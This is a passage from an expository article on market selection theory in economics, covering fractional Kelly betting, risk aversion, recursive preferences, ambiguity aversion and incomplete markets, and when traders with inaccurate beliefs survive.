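Results on fractional Kelly betting support the same conclusion. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues simulated two bettors who put the probability of an event at 0.3 and 0.8 when it was actually 0.6. When both bet the full Kelly amount, only the 0.8 bettor survived. With smaller bets both survived, and at 1% of the Kelly amount the average price matched the true probability. With a third bettor at 0.5, all three survived at 1%, but the 0.3 bettor vanished as the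 bets got larger. The researchers conjectured that the average price approaches the true probability as the fraction of the Kelly amount that bettors stake approaches zero.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, confirmed the conjecture using an approximation, but found that the average price is generally wrong at any fixed fraction. They repeated the 1% experiment a million times for each of nine true probabilities and found a bias in many of them. Kets and colleagues had missed it because their margins of error were too wide. The bias is towards the bettor with the lower relative entropy. In Lena and Marek's market, the price at which neither gains on the other is 0.4995 if they bet 1% of the Kelly amount, 0.483 if they bet a quarter and 0.45 if they bet half. The bias is negligible for very small bets but substantial for the half and quarter bets that Bottazzi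 and Giachini consider realistic.

If both bettors survive, the average price always has a lower relative entropy from the truth than either belief, but it can still be further from the truth in percentage points than one of the beliefs. In one example, the true probability is 0.2, the bettors' beliefs are 0.1 and 0.32, and both bet 96% of the Kelly amount. The average price is 0.319, which is about 12 points from the truth, while the belief of 0.1 is 10 points from it.

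Bottazzi and Giachini also doubt that people bet little enough for prices to become very accurate. Betting 1% of the Kelly amount out of caution would imply a relative risk aversion of about 75 to 120, but in a laboratory experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, at most 6% of participants had a value above 1.37. This objection is weaker if people bet little because they trust the market. Betting 1% then means thinking the price reflects 99 times as much evidence as one's own opinion, which is plausible for an amateur in a large market.

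Small bets can also make prices worse for a time. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price was still volatile after 150 rounds. Wealth remained spread among bettors with very different opinions, so each outcome moved the price a lot. The price behaved like an average of past outcomes that weighted each round 4% less than the next. Betting less therefore helps most when there are only a few traders and their opinions fall on both sides of the truth. If there are many opinions and some are nearly correct, full Kelly betting shifts wealth to the more accurate traders sooner.

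Traders also need to keep some opinion of their own. Bottazzi and Giachini considered a fractional Kelly bettor who starts with their own belief but replaces it each day with the previous day's price, while the other bettor's belief never changes. Whatever the outcome, the price moves closer to the other bettor's belief every day and eventually reaches it, even if the copier knew the truth at the start. A copier too poor to affect the price would have made money in the cases they examined, but a rich copier removes useful information from the market.

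Prices can also fail to improve on the best opinion when traders are bolder than logarithmic utility implies. Dindo and Massari simulated four traders with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 who read the consensus directly from prices. The true probability was 0.5. Two traders gave a weight of 0.05 to their own opinions, which were 0.4 and 0.7, and the other two gave a weight of 0.2 to theirs, which were 0.2 and 0.8. In one run, the traders with moderate opinions took over the market, and prices became more accurate than the best opinion. In another run with the same true probability, early losses left the moderate traders following prices that the other two had made inaccurate. The moderate traders vanished from the market, and prices ended up less accurate than the best opinion.

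Luck can also decide the winner between two bettors. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Betting, Selection, and Luck*, give a simple test, which is to work out who gains on average when each bettor in turn owns nearly everything. If the poorer bettor gains in both cases, as with Lena and Marek when they follow the price, both survive. If the richer bettor gains in both cases, whoever gets far enough ahead wins. This was true of Carla and Bruno when everyone had to save the same fraction of their wealth, and Bruno won because he started out rich. If Carla had been rich instead, the price would have been near 0.6, she would have staked 60% on rain, and Bruno would have lost.

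## When do attitudes to risk change who wins?

If all traders have the same constant relative risk aversion and the usual form of utility, higher risk aversion slows the shift of wealth between them but doesn't change who wins. The winner can change if the economy keeps growing and some traders are more risk-averse than others, or if a trader's attitude to risk doesn't determine how willing they are to save. In some of these cases, an optimist outlasts someone who knows the true probabilities.

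### Caution and speed

If two equally patient traders i and j have the same γ, so that marginal utility is c^(−γ), the first-order condition for weights λ and beliefs p becomes

(cᵢ/cⱼ)^γ = (λᵢ/λⱼ) × (pᵢ/pⱼ).

Taking the root gives the 1/γ rule mentioned earlier, by which caution slows selection:

cᵢ/cⱼ = [(λᵢ/λⱼ) × (pᵢ/pⱼ)]^(1/γ).

If the likelihood ratio grows without limit, so does any positive power of it, so the same trader wins whatever γ is.

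In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley give the exponent in a related formula as 1/(1 − γ). This must be a slip, because with γ = 2 it would make the accurate trader lose, and their own optimal rule gives 1/γ. In their example, traders bet on a coin at even odds and choose how much to save. After a head, the wealth of a trader who puts the chance of heads at q is multiplied by (2βq)^(1/γ). The ratio of two traders' factors is therefore the ratio of their beliefs raised to the power 1/γ.

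### Economies that keep growing

When total consumption stays within fixed bounds, differences in γ don't affect who survives either. Growth changes this. Let the total be Yₜ, growing at an average rate of g per period, and let sᵢ be trader i's share of it, so that cᵢ = sᵢYₜ. With different values of γ, the logarithm of the first-order condition is

γᵢ ln sᵢ − γⱼ ln sⱼ = ln(λᵢ/λⱼ) + t ln(βᵢ/βⱼ) + ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) − (γᵢ − γⱼ) ln Yₜ.

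Dividing by t and letting t grow, the right-hand side tends to

[ln βᵢ − D(p‖qᵢ) − γᵢg] − [ln βⱼ − D(p‖qⱼ) − γⱼg].

If this is positive, the left-hand side grows without limit. Trader i's share cannot exceed one, so trader j's share must tend to zero. The survival index in a growing economy is therefore the old index minus γg.

At 2% growth, having a γ that is one unit lower offsets about 0.02 nats of forecast error per period, which is about the size of Bruno's error. Suppose Anna and Bruno bet once a year, are equally patient, and live in an economy that grows by 2% a year whether or not it rains. If Anna has γ = 3 and Bruno has γ = 1, her deductions are 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 and his are 0.02 + 0.020 = 0.04. Bruno ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices come to imply a 50% chance of rain.

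As with patience, the size of the effect depends on how often people bet. If they bet daily, the economy grows by only about 0.00005 per bet, and one unit of γ offsets an error of about half a percentage point in the chance of rain.

Yan derived an index of this kind for investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. It adds up each investor's disadvantages, so the investor with the lowest index survives. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with wrong beliefs dominate, because the disadvantage from a small error is proportional to the square of the error. A small advantage can therefore offset a fairly large error. If growth averages 2% a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an investor with γ = 1.9 can misjudge the average by almost 0.2 of a point and still outlast an accurate investor with γ = 2.

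Although γ is called risk aversion, Blume and Easley point out that the growth term would be there even if the future were certain. If the example had no weather, bread would grow by 2% a year for sure, and Anna and Bruno would both know it. As people get richer, another loaf is worth less to them, and with γ = 3 its value to Anna falls quickly. She would want to eat some of her future bread now, so she would borrow from Bruno.

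When Bruno owns nearly everything, the interest rate is just high enough for him to accept consumption growth of 2% a year. At that rate Anna chooses growth of only 0.67%, so her share halves about every 52 years. She loses because she is less willing to postpone consumption, even though neither takes any risk. In the usual form of utility, γ measures both this unwillingness to shift consumption over time and the dislike of risk.

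The effect reverses in a shrinking economy, where the trader with the higher γ has the advantage. It also changes if people judge their consumption against a rising standard of living. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) divides each person's consumption by a standard that follows total consumption raised to the power h. Putting this into the first-order condition replaces γ in the growth term with γ − h(γ − 1), so someone with γ = 3 and h = 0.5 competes like someone with γ = 2. Muraviev finds that when everyone has the same γ above 1, the person with the highest h survives.

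### Same utility, different wealth

If everyone has the same constant γ, the growth term cancels and accurate traders win even in a growing economy. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) examined when this holds for other utility functions, using two traders who differ only in their beliefs. The accurate trader wins if total consumption is bounded, or if relative risk aversion stays below some limit however rich people become. If both can rise without limit, the outcome depends on how fast risk aversion rises compared with how much the traders disagree.

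Exponential utility, with marginal utility e^(−c), is a simple example. Relative risk aversion then equals consumption, so it rises without limit in a growing economy. If Anna and Bruno have equal weights and both consume something, the first-order condition becomes

c_Anna − c_Bruno = ln(p_Anna/p_Bruno).

After 1,000 days with a typical amount of rain, Anna eats about 20 loaves a day more than Bruno, whatever the total. If the total has grown to 40,000 loaves a day, she eats about 20,010 and he eats about 19,990. Her lead in loaves keeps growing, but if the total grows exponentially, both their shares tend to one half.

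Kogan and colleagues call constant relative risk aversion a knife-edge case, because selection can fail for utility functions that are arbitrarily close to it. But selection fails only if relative risk aversion grows without limit, which means people would have to become ever less willing to risk a given percentage of their wealth as they got richer.

### Noise traders and expected returns

The noise-trader literature gave a different reason why inaccurate traders might last. Traders who are too confident or too optimistic hold more risky assets, which pay more on average. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues published a model in 1990 in which noise traders earn higher expected returns for this reason. They recognised that the model cannot determine whether noise traders would survive, because it fixes their number in each generation.

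In 1991, De Long and colleagues modeled the survival of noise traders. In their model, each asset's return has a common part and a part specific to the asset. Noise traders underestimate how much the specific part varies, so they take risks that informed traders avoid. De Long and colleagues argued that this could let noise traders as a group come to dominate the market.

Blume and Easley object that survival depends on the expected logarithm of wealth, not on expected returns. They also object that the 1991 model fixes prices in advance, so its traders are not really trading with one another. If noise traders came to dominate a real market, prices would move to reflect their beliefs, and informed traders might then profit by betting against them.

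Their third objection, already mentioned, is that a lucky few can sustain the group's wealth forever only if there are infinitely many traders. Suppose each trader bets on a separate coin at even odds, and each coin has a 60% chance of heads. Informed traders know this, while noise traders believe the chance is 80%. Everyone has logarithmic utility and saves the same fraction of their wealth. The two groups are the same size, and all traders start with the same wealth.

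A noise trader's expected wealth grows by about 7.7% per round relative to an informed trader's, because heads is the better bet and the noise trader stakes more on it. But the relative entropy of believing that heads has probability 0.8 is 0.105, so the noise trader's wealth typically shrinks by about 10% per round relative to the informed trader's. After 100 rounds, the noise trader's expected wealth is about 1,700 times the informed trader's, but the noise trader typically has only about 1/35,000 as much wealth as the informed trader.

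The result therefore depends on whether one takes the limit in the number of traders or in time first. As time passes, the noise traders' share of the total tends to one if there are infinitely many traders, but to zero if there is any fixed, finite number of them. Blume and Easley argue that the finite case is the right one to calculate because real economies contain a finite number of people.

Real markets don't last forever either, so it matters which limit describes them better. The noise traders' total wealth keeps pace with its expectation only while the group includes people who have won about 86% of their bets. After 100 rounds, a group would need roughly 75 million members to contain, on average, one person with at least 86 wins. After 200 rounds, it would need more than a thousand trillion members to contain, on average, one with at least 172. The noise traders' advantage as a group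 can therefore matter for a while in a large market, but making the group larger extends that time very little. The advantage also depends on the traders making separate bets, because if they all bet on the same coin, the group is no luckier than one member.

### When traders consume only at the end

An optimist can nevertheless win in a model where traders set the prices. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan and colleagues let traders consume only at a final date T. Two traders start with equal wealth and have the same γ of at least 1. One knows the average growth rate of the dividend that a stock will pay at T, while the other overestimates it by e per year. If annual growth has standard deviation σ, their solution implies that the logarithm of the optimist's final wealth relative to the accurate trader's typically grows with the length of the horizon at a rate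 of

(1/γ) × [(γ − 1)e − e²/(2σ²)]

per year. A moderate optimist therefore wins if e is positive but less than 2(γ − 1)σ². With γ = 3 and σ = 15%, this means overestimating growth by anything up to 9 percentage points a year. The optimist does best by overestimating it by 4.5 points, when the rate is 1.5% a year.

The term e²/(2σ²) is the relative entropy of the optimist's belief, so inaccuracy still counts against the optimist as usual. The other term comes from the weights in the first-order condition. In a single economy that continues forever, the weights are fixed and stop mattering. Here each horizon T is a separate economy, and the optimist's relative weight has to grow exponentially with T to keep starting wealth equal. If γ is above 1, this growth can outpace the likelihood ratio.

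An accurate trader with γ = 3 holds less of the stock than would make their wealth grow fastest. A moderately optimistic trader with the same γ holds more, which is closer to that amount. Carla made up the difference by saving more, since she could choose how much to eat each day, but the accurate trader cannot do this because nobody consumes before the final date.

Kogan and colleagues also showed that traders can affect prices after losing nearly all their wealth. In a one-period example, a trader with almost no money buys most of the output in the worst states. Output is so scarce in those states that a small purchase greatly raises its price. The price of a stock relative to a safe bond falls to about half what it would be without this trader.

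The effect can be much larger over a long horizon. Suppose traders have logarithmic utility, σ is 15%, and the final date is 400 years away. A pessimist who underestimates growth by 4.5 points a year typically has about 0.25% of the wealth after 133 years. The stock's price relative to the bond would then be about one four-hundredth of its level if everyone were accurate. This requires a bond that matures centuries later and traders who care only about that date. Kogan and colleagues assumed in *Market Selection* that people consume throughout. They found that, with constant relative risk aversion, the less accurate trader has no lasting effect on the prices of claims to consumption in individual states.

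### Separating risk from saving

Recursive preferences separate the dislike of risk from the unwillingness to shift consumption over time. In the version developed by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, a person's utility at date t is

Uₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^(1−ρ) + βMₜ^(1−ρ)]^(1/(1−ρ)), where Mₜ = (E[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)).

The person first replaces the next period's uncertain utility with a sure amount Mₜ that they consider just as good. A higher γ makes this amount smaller, so γ measures dislike of risk. They then combine Mₜ with today's consumption, and ρ measures how much they dislike consumption that changes over time. The *intertemporal elasticity of substitution* is 1/ρ. If ρ = γ, the person ranks plans as they would under the usual form of utility.

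A person with ρ = 1 always saves the fraction β of their wealth, however good the available investments are. Carla, with γ = 1/3, lost her money to Bruno when everyone had to save the same fraction. If she also had ρ = 1, she would choose that fraction herself and lose in the same way. The saving rate that seemed to explain her loss can therefore result from sensible planning.

Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, works out when this happens. A trader's index at given prices is the logarithm of the fraction they save, minus the relative entropy of their stakes. Dindo calls these stakes *effective beliefs*, because a trader with logarithmic utility who held those beliefs would make the same bets. If a trader believes the chance of rain is q and the price of a wet ticket is π (with the two prices scaled to add up to one), the share of savings they bet on rain is

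a = q^(1/γ)π^(1−1/γ) / [q^(1/γ)π^(1−1/γ) + (1 − q)^(1/γ)(1 − π)^(1−1/γ)].

With a higher γ, the price matters more and the trader's own belief matters less.

In Dindo's main example, the economy doubles in one state, which we can call a wet year, and stays the same size in the other, a dry year. Each state has a probability of one half, and Anna knows this. All traders have the same discount factor and ρ = 1, so they save the same fraction and only their bets matter. A trader's wealth grows fastest if they stake 50% on a wet year. The table gives the stakes that follow from Dindo's formulas when Anna trades against each of three rivals, who all have the same γ as her.

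| Rival | Rival's belief in a wet year | γ | Stakes on wet when Anna is rich (Anna, rival) | Stakes on wet when the rival is rich (Anna, rival) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 0.7 | 2 | 33%, 43% | 43%, 54% | Olga wins |
| Oskar | 0.8 | 2 | 33%, 50% | 50%, 67% | Both survive |
| Pavel | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62%, 30% | 81%, 52% | Either may win |

With γ = 2, Anna is too cautious to buy many wet tickets, even though bread is plentiful in wet years and the tickets are cheap. Olga is just as cautious, but her optimism partly makes up for it. Her stakes are therefore closer to 50% than Anna's at any price the market can reach, and Anna vanishes even though her beliefs are accurate.

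Oskar's optimism offsets his caution exactly when Anna is rich and sets the prices. When he is rich, his own demand raises the price of wet tickets, and his stake becomes too large. Each gains on the other when poor, so both survive. Against Pavel, Anna's problem is that she is too bold. With γ = 0.3, traders react strongly when prices differ from their beliefs, so the poorer trader bets too heavily, and whoever gets far enough ahead wins.

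Anna would survive against Olga if ρ were 2 instead of 1, because their preferences would then take the usual form. When Anna is rich, her bets lose her 0.050 a year relative to Olga, but she would save about 10% more than Olga does, which adds 0.093. Her net gain is 0.044 a year, half the relative entropy of Olga's belief, as the 1/γ rule requires. Under the usual form of utility, the effects of γ on betting and on saving always cancel, so only accuracy and patience determine who wins.

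Dindo shows that these results hold under small changes in beliefs, attitudes to risk and growth, so they don't require a coincidence such as an exact tie between survival indexes. They do depend on the growth in wet years. If the total were the same in every state, prices would be fair whenever Anna was rich, and she would stake exactly the right amount. It could not then be certain that she would vanish, though she could still lose on some paths.

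### When optimists survive

Borovička (2011), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, studies an economy that grows with random fluctuations. Its two traders have the same recursive preferences but disagree about the average growth rate, and they never change their minds. Like Bottazzi and Giachini, Borovička compares the logarithmic growth rates of the traders' wealth when one is almost broke and the other sets the prices.

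Three things affect how fast the poor trader's wealth grows. An optimist holds more of the stock and earns the *risk premium*, the extra return that cautious people require for holding it. But a riskier portfolio has a lower average logarithmic return for the same average return. Optimists also expect high returns, so they save more if ρ is below 1 and less if ρ is above 1.

The parameters in this example come from QuantEcon's lecture on the model, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*. Growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, and the optimist overestimates its average by half a point. With γ = 5 and ρ = 0.67, a poor optimist borrows enough to hold stock worth 3.5 times their wealth. When the optimist is rich, stock is so expensive that it earns 0.3 points a year less than a safe asset, and a poor accurate trader sells it short. The table gives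 the poorer trader's average advantage in log wealth growth, in percentage points a year. The last column shows the optimist under the usual form of utility.

| Source of advantage | Poor optimist, ρ = 0.67 | Poor accurate trader, ρ = 0.67 | Poor optimist, ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | +0.500 | +0.750 | +0.500 |
| Volatility | −0.225 | −0.025 | −0.225 |
| Saving | +0.554 | +0.062 | −0.900 |
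| Total | +0.829 | +0.787 | −0.625 |

With ρ = 0.67, each trader's share of wealth tends to grow when it is small, so both survive. With ρ = 5, the optimist's bets still do better than the accurate trader's, but the optimist saves too little to survive.

The outcome also depends on γ. If ρ stays at 0.67, the results are as follows.

| γ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either trader may win |
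| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate trader wins |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist wins |

At high γ, the risk premium is large and the optimist's portfolio is less extreme, which is why the optimist eventually wins.

A formula in the QuantEcon lecture explains the general pattern. Let G₁ and G₂ be each trader's advantage in log wealth growth when that trader is poor, and let ω₁ and ω₂ be their errors about average growth, divided by its standard deviation. Then

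G₁ + G₂ = (ω₁ − ω₂)² × (1/ρ − 1/γ) / γ.

Both traders can survive only if both advantages are positive, which requires γ > ρ. Either trader can win only if both advantages are negative, which requires γ < ρ. If γ = ρ, the advantages add up to zero, so one trader, the more accurate one, gains whether rich or poor. As the table shows, γ > ρ does not guarantee that both traders survive.

Pessimists find it harder to survive because they hold less stock and miss out on the risk premium. If the error is the same size but pessimistic, and γ is no higher than 6, the pessimist and an accurate trader both survive only if ρ is below about 0.51, according to QuantEcon. A surviving pessimist saves heavily because they expect to earn a lot from selling large amounts of stock short.

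Borovička notes that models of asset prices often use values of γ greater than ρ, and takes the results as support for models in which disagreement lasts. Those values come from fitting models to asset returns, so they don't establish that real traders have such preferences or that inaccurate traders have survived because of them. The forces also act slowly. In the numerical case, a poor optimist gains 0.83% a year on average, but luck changes the ratio of wealth by about 5% in a typical year, so it would take about a century before the optimist was 95% likely to have gained at all.

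### Ambiguity aversion

Some people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. In one model, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a set of probabilities and judges each plan by the one that makes it look worst. Blume and Easley describe a 2008 study by Condie of what happens when such people trade in a complete market with expected-utility traders who have correct beliefs.

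Suppose Rosa thinks the chance of a wet year could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, while Anna knows it is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. If the total amount of bread is constant, Anna's presence keeps the price of a wet ticket at 0.5. Rosa judges a bet on a wet year as if the chance of one were 0.3, and a bet on a dry year as if the chance of a wet one were 0.7, so she refuses both. She keeps the same amount of bread in every state and survives, but has no effect on prices.

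Now suppose the economy doubles in wet years. If Anna is rich, the price of a wet ticket is 1/3. Rosa still refuses to bet, because the probability of a wet year might be only 0.3, which is below that price. She holds the same amount in both states, which means staking 1/3 of her savings on wet years. She loses 0.059 nats a year relative to Anna, who earns the return for bearing all the risk. If Rosa's range were narrower, from 0.4 to 0.6, she would buy some wet tickets, behave like someone who believed the probability was 0.4, and lose 0.020 nats a year.

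Condie proved that an ambiguity-averse trader vanishes against an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs when the economy's total endowment is uncertain and the true probabilities lie within the range the ambiguity-averse trader considers. Blume and Easley conclude that this kind of ambiguity aversion cannot explain lasting price anomalies if anyone in the market maximises expected utility with correct beliefs.

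The result may not extend to other departures from expected utility. Dindo cites a 2015 paper by Guerdjikova and Sciubba, on ambiguity-averse investors, as one in which different beliefs persist. In a model by Easley and Yang from the same year, a trader who especially dislikes losses vanishes when competing with one who has recursive preferences, unless the first trader saves more.

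## What if traders cannot bet on everything?

If traders cannot bet on everything, an accurate trader may have no way to win money from an inaccurate one. Survival then depends on who can bet on what, and with whom, as well as on beliefs and patience. An inaccurate trader can survive or even take over, and a trader who has correct beliefs and is as patient as everyone else can still vanish.

### Why the theorem breaks down

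In the simplest case, nobody trades. Anna and Bruno each earn one loaf a day whatever the weather, and the only asset is a bond that pays one loaf tomorrow. Anna correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and Bruno puts it at 0.5, but neither has any reason to save or borrow, because both expect to earn the same tomorrow as today. Each eats a loaf a day for ever, so Bruno survives. They would like to bet with each other on the weather but have no asset that lets them, so the allocation isn't Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs.

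In a complete market, the first-order condition holds separately in every history, and this is what ties the traders' marginal utilities to the likelihood ratio of their beliefs. With a single asset, a trader can only check that buying slightly more or less of it would not help. If the asset costs q today and pays r tomorrow, where r may depend on the state, this means that

q uᵢ′(cᵢ) = βᵢ Eᵢ[ r uᵢ′(Cᵢ) ],

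where cᵢ is trader i's consumption today, Cᵢ is their consumption tomorrow, and the expectation Eᵢ uses their own beliefs. The condition restricts only an average over tomorrow's states, not each state separately.

Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, work out what remains of the law for marginal utilities. Let

mᵢ = r uᵢ′(Cᵢ) / Eᵢ[ r uᵢ′(Cᵢ) ],

which compares the value of the asset's payoff to trader i in the state that occurs with the value they expected. Then

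uⱼ′(Cⱼ)/uᵢ′(Cᵢ) = (βᵢ/βⱼ) × (mⱼ/mᵢ) × uⱼ′(cⱼ)/uᵢ′(cᵢ).

In a complete market, mⱼ/mᵢ equals the day's likelihood ratio, pᵢ/pⱼ, which gives the earlier theorem. In an incomplete market, mⱼ/mᵢ also depends on the traders' incomes and utility functions and on what the asset pays. For Anna and Bruno, mⱼ/mᵢ is 1 every day, whatever they believe about rain.

### An optimist who saves too much

Blume and Easley constructed an economy in which an optimist gains wealth relative to an accurate trader. A third trader sells the only asset, which always doubles the buyer's money in one period. Anna knows this, but Stefan is certain that it will triple his money, and he never revises that belief. Anna and Stefan both have relative risk aversion of 1/2, a discount factor of 1/√8 ≈ 0.354, the same starting wealth and no later income.

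Someone with these preferences who expects a return of R wants their consumption to grow by a factor of (βR)^(1/γ) = R²/8. If they save a share s of their wealth, they expect it to grow by a factor of sR, so they choose s = R/8. Anna expects a return of 2 and saves 1/4 of her wealth, while Stefan expects 3 and saves 3/8.

Both actually earn a return of 2, so after one period Anna has 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 of her previous wealth and Stefan has 2 × 3/8 = 3/4 of his. The ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half each period, so after ten periods he has about 58 times as much as she does.

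With these numbers, both Stefan and Anna get poorer. Stefan outlasts Anna, but his wealth eventually becomes negligible compared with that of the seller, who has a steady income. He would survive if the discount factor were slightly higher. At 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, he would save half his wealth each period and his wealth would stay constant, while Anna would save a third of hers and become a third poorer each period.

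Anna is acting rationally when she eats more early on, because a return of 2 is too low to make waiting worthwhile for someone so impatient. But she has no way to profit from Stefan's error. If she could sell him tickets that pay only when the asset triples his money, he would buy them and she would never have to pay out. This example would then have no equilibrium, because Stefan is completely certain, but Blume and Easley also have a version in which the traders are less sure. In that version, adding the missing security completes the market and the optimist vanishes.

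Optimism helped Stefan only because γ was below 1. With γ = 2, he would save about 18% less than Anna and become poorer relative to her. A pessimist who expected a return of 1.5 would save about 15% more than Anna and become richer relative to her. Blume and Easley wrote in 2006 that payoff functions can matter for survival when markets are incomplete, and this is one way they can.

### Vanishing with correct beliefs

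Beker and Chattopadhyay point out that this kind of example depends on disagreement. If Stefan knew the truth, everyone would agree that the future was certain, and one asset would be enough to complete the market. Beker and Chattopadhyay therefore built an example in which a trader can vanish even though nobody is wrong.

Tomas owns the first year's harvest and has no income after that, so he lives off his investments. He has logarithmic utility. Ulla earns the whole harvest in every later year, and her γ is not 1. They have the same discount factor, and both know the chances of a good harvest. The only asset pays in proportion to the harvest. Beker and Chattopadhyay prove that Tomas vanishes with probability one. He still vanishes if he is slightly more patient than Ulla, or if she is slightly wrong about the harvest.

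To see how fast this can happen, suppose the harvest Z is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and Ulla has γ = 3. Once Tomas is poor, Ulla's preferences determine the asset's price, and the logarithm of his wealth changes on average each year by

(1 − γ) E[ln Z] − ln E[Z^(1−γ)] = −0.69 + 0.47 = −0.22.

His wealth typically shrinks by about 20% a year. The formula is negative whenever γ is not 1 and the harvest is uncertain, because the logarithm of an average is greater than the average of the logarithms.

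Ulla is very cautious and would pay well for insurance against a bad harvest. In a complete market, Tomas would sell it to her, and the premiums would stop his wealth from shrinking on average. In this incomplete market, he can only buy an asset whose payoff rises and falls exactly as the harvest does. His wealth shrinks on average even though his beliefs could not be more accurate, so Beker and Chattopadhyay conclude that no measure of the accuracy of beliefs can determine who survives in such markets.

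They also prove a general result for two equally patient traders and one asset that always pays something. If the market remains effectively incomplete forever and the likelihood ratio of the traders' beliefs stays within fixed bounds, then either one trader vanishes or both traders' consumption comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. In a complete market, two traders with the same beliefs and discount factor would each keep their consumption above some fixed level. Missing markets make the ratio of marginal utilities fluctuate, and over unlimited time some runs of bad luck will last long enough to bring a trader's consumption close to zero.

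### Mistakes that don't affect trades

A trader can also have badly wrong beliefs that don't affect what they do. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, with equal probability, and Vera will eat 1, 2 or 4 loaves respectively. She has logarithmic utility and can trade only a bond. How much she wants to save depends on her expected marginal utility, which is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 7/12 if she knows the true probabilities. It is also 7/12 if she believes the probabilities are about 43%, 3% and 53%, so she would make the same trades with either belief. In a complete market, she would lose about 0.52 nats a day with the second belief, 26 times as much as Bruno loses with his.

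*Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) uses this idea to show that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs. If there are fewer securities than states, a survivor's trades are consistent with many beliefs, some of which never approach the truth. Beker and Chattopadhyay call an earlier example by Coury and Sciubba degenerate, because it changes beliefs in just the way that leaves demand the same.

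Vera's mistake has no effect on prices, but Coury and Sciubba show that a survivor's mistakes can affect them. Suppose Anna and Wanda each earn one loaf in a bad year and two in a good year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Both have logarithmic utility and can trade only a bond. Anna knows the odds and has a discount factor of 0.95. Wanda's is only 0.90, but she thinks the chance of a bad year is 58%. Her fear of a bad year makes her want to save more, which offsets her impatience. They therefore value the bond equally, don't trade, and live on their incomes for ever, although Wanda is less patient and less accurate. If she learned the true odds, she would want to borrow from Anna, and the interest rate would rise.

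This works only if Wanda's two faults cancel exactly. *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) describes an economy that doesn't appear to need such a coincidence. Some people in it know how income changes over time, and others learn this by Bayes' rule. The learners lose wealth in a complete market, but when people can trade only a risk-free bond, the learners gain wealth and those who know the truth borrow until they reach their debt limit. Both groups survive in the bond economy. Beliefs can affect wealth there only through saving, as in Stefan's case, so anyone whose beliefs lead them to save more will gain.

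In other markets, the winner depends on what has happened recently. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models lenders who choose between risky bonds and cash. Wealth moves to the optimists while borrowers repay and to the pessimists after widespread default. A lender who expects defaults can hold cash but cannot buy a security that pays only when borrowers default.

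### Income that traders cannot promise away

In a complete market, Bruno can earn a loaf a day and still end up eating almost nothing, because he has promised nearly all of his future income to Anna. If he can't make such promises, his income keeps him in the market.

In the simple betting market, Anna and Bruno stake all their wealth each day in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose they also split new income equally each day, that this income makes up 1% of total wealth, and that they cannot bet it before it arrives. Bruno's share of wealth can then never fall below 0.5%, and it is usually much larger. By a rough calculation, it averages about 28% in the long run, so the price of a wet ticket averages about 0.57 instead of approaching 0.6. If new income makes up only 0.1% of total wealth each day, Bruno's average share is about 8%. His bets lose money so slowly that even a small income replaces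 much of what he loses.

Beker and Chattopadhyay prove a related result for economies with a single asset. They assume that traders' debts stay below a fixed bound, that income depends only on the current state, and that the probabilities of tomorrow's states depend only on today's state. For most ways of dividing income among traders, a trader whose income never falls below some positive amount cannot vanish, whatever their beliefs or discount factor. A trader whose consumption was tending to zero would have to spend nearly all their income on repaying debt. They could then sustain only one level of debt through a long run of any given state. Since different states usually require different levels, the debt would eventually exceed the bound.

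A trader who survives this way may still come close to eating nothing at times. Both traders will if they are equally patient and the conditions of the earlier theorem hold. Bruno avoids this in the betting market because he cannot borrow against his income.

Borrowing limits can arise even when traders can buy every Arrow security. In Tsyrennikov's *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default*, people can break their promises, so lenders accept only promises that the borrower will want to keep. People who disagree bet heavily, and the resulting borrowing limits are always active. Wealth is volatile, which makes consumption and asset prices vary more.

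### Traders with access to different assets

So far, everyone in a market could trade the same assets. In practice, some institutions are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, and by one estimate about half of American households own stocks. *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) studies traders who face different restrictions of this kind. Each trader can make trades whose payoffs differ between some states but not between others, and all trade takes place at the start.

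Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and half of all wet days are stormy while the rest bring only drizzle. Yusuf knows the chance of rain but thinks that storms have a probability of 0.1 and drizzle 0.5, when the truth is 0.3 for each. If he can buy only wet and dry tickets, and earns the same on both kinds of wet day, his mistake about storms doesn't affect his trades. If he can also bet on storms, his beliefs cost him

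0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.18 nats a day.

With logarithmic utility, his wealth relative to an equally patient trader who knows the odds would then halve about every four days.

Guerdjikova and Quiggin find that, where the restrictions matter, a trader survives if their survival index is at least as high as that of every trader who can bet on finer distinctions between states. An inaccurate trader can therefore survive if the more accurate traders face tighter restrictions. If each trader can trade between two states that nobody else can trade between, everyone survives, whatever their beliefs and discount factors. But if an unrestricted trader with correct beliefs joins such a market, the survivors must all have correct beliefs and the same discount factor.

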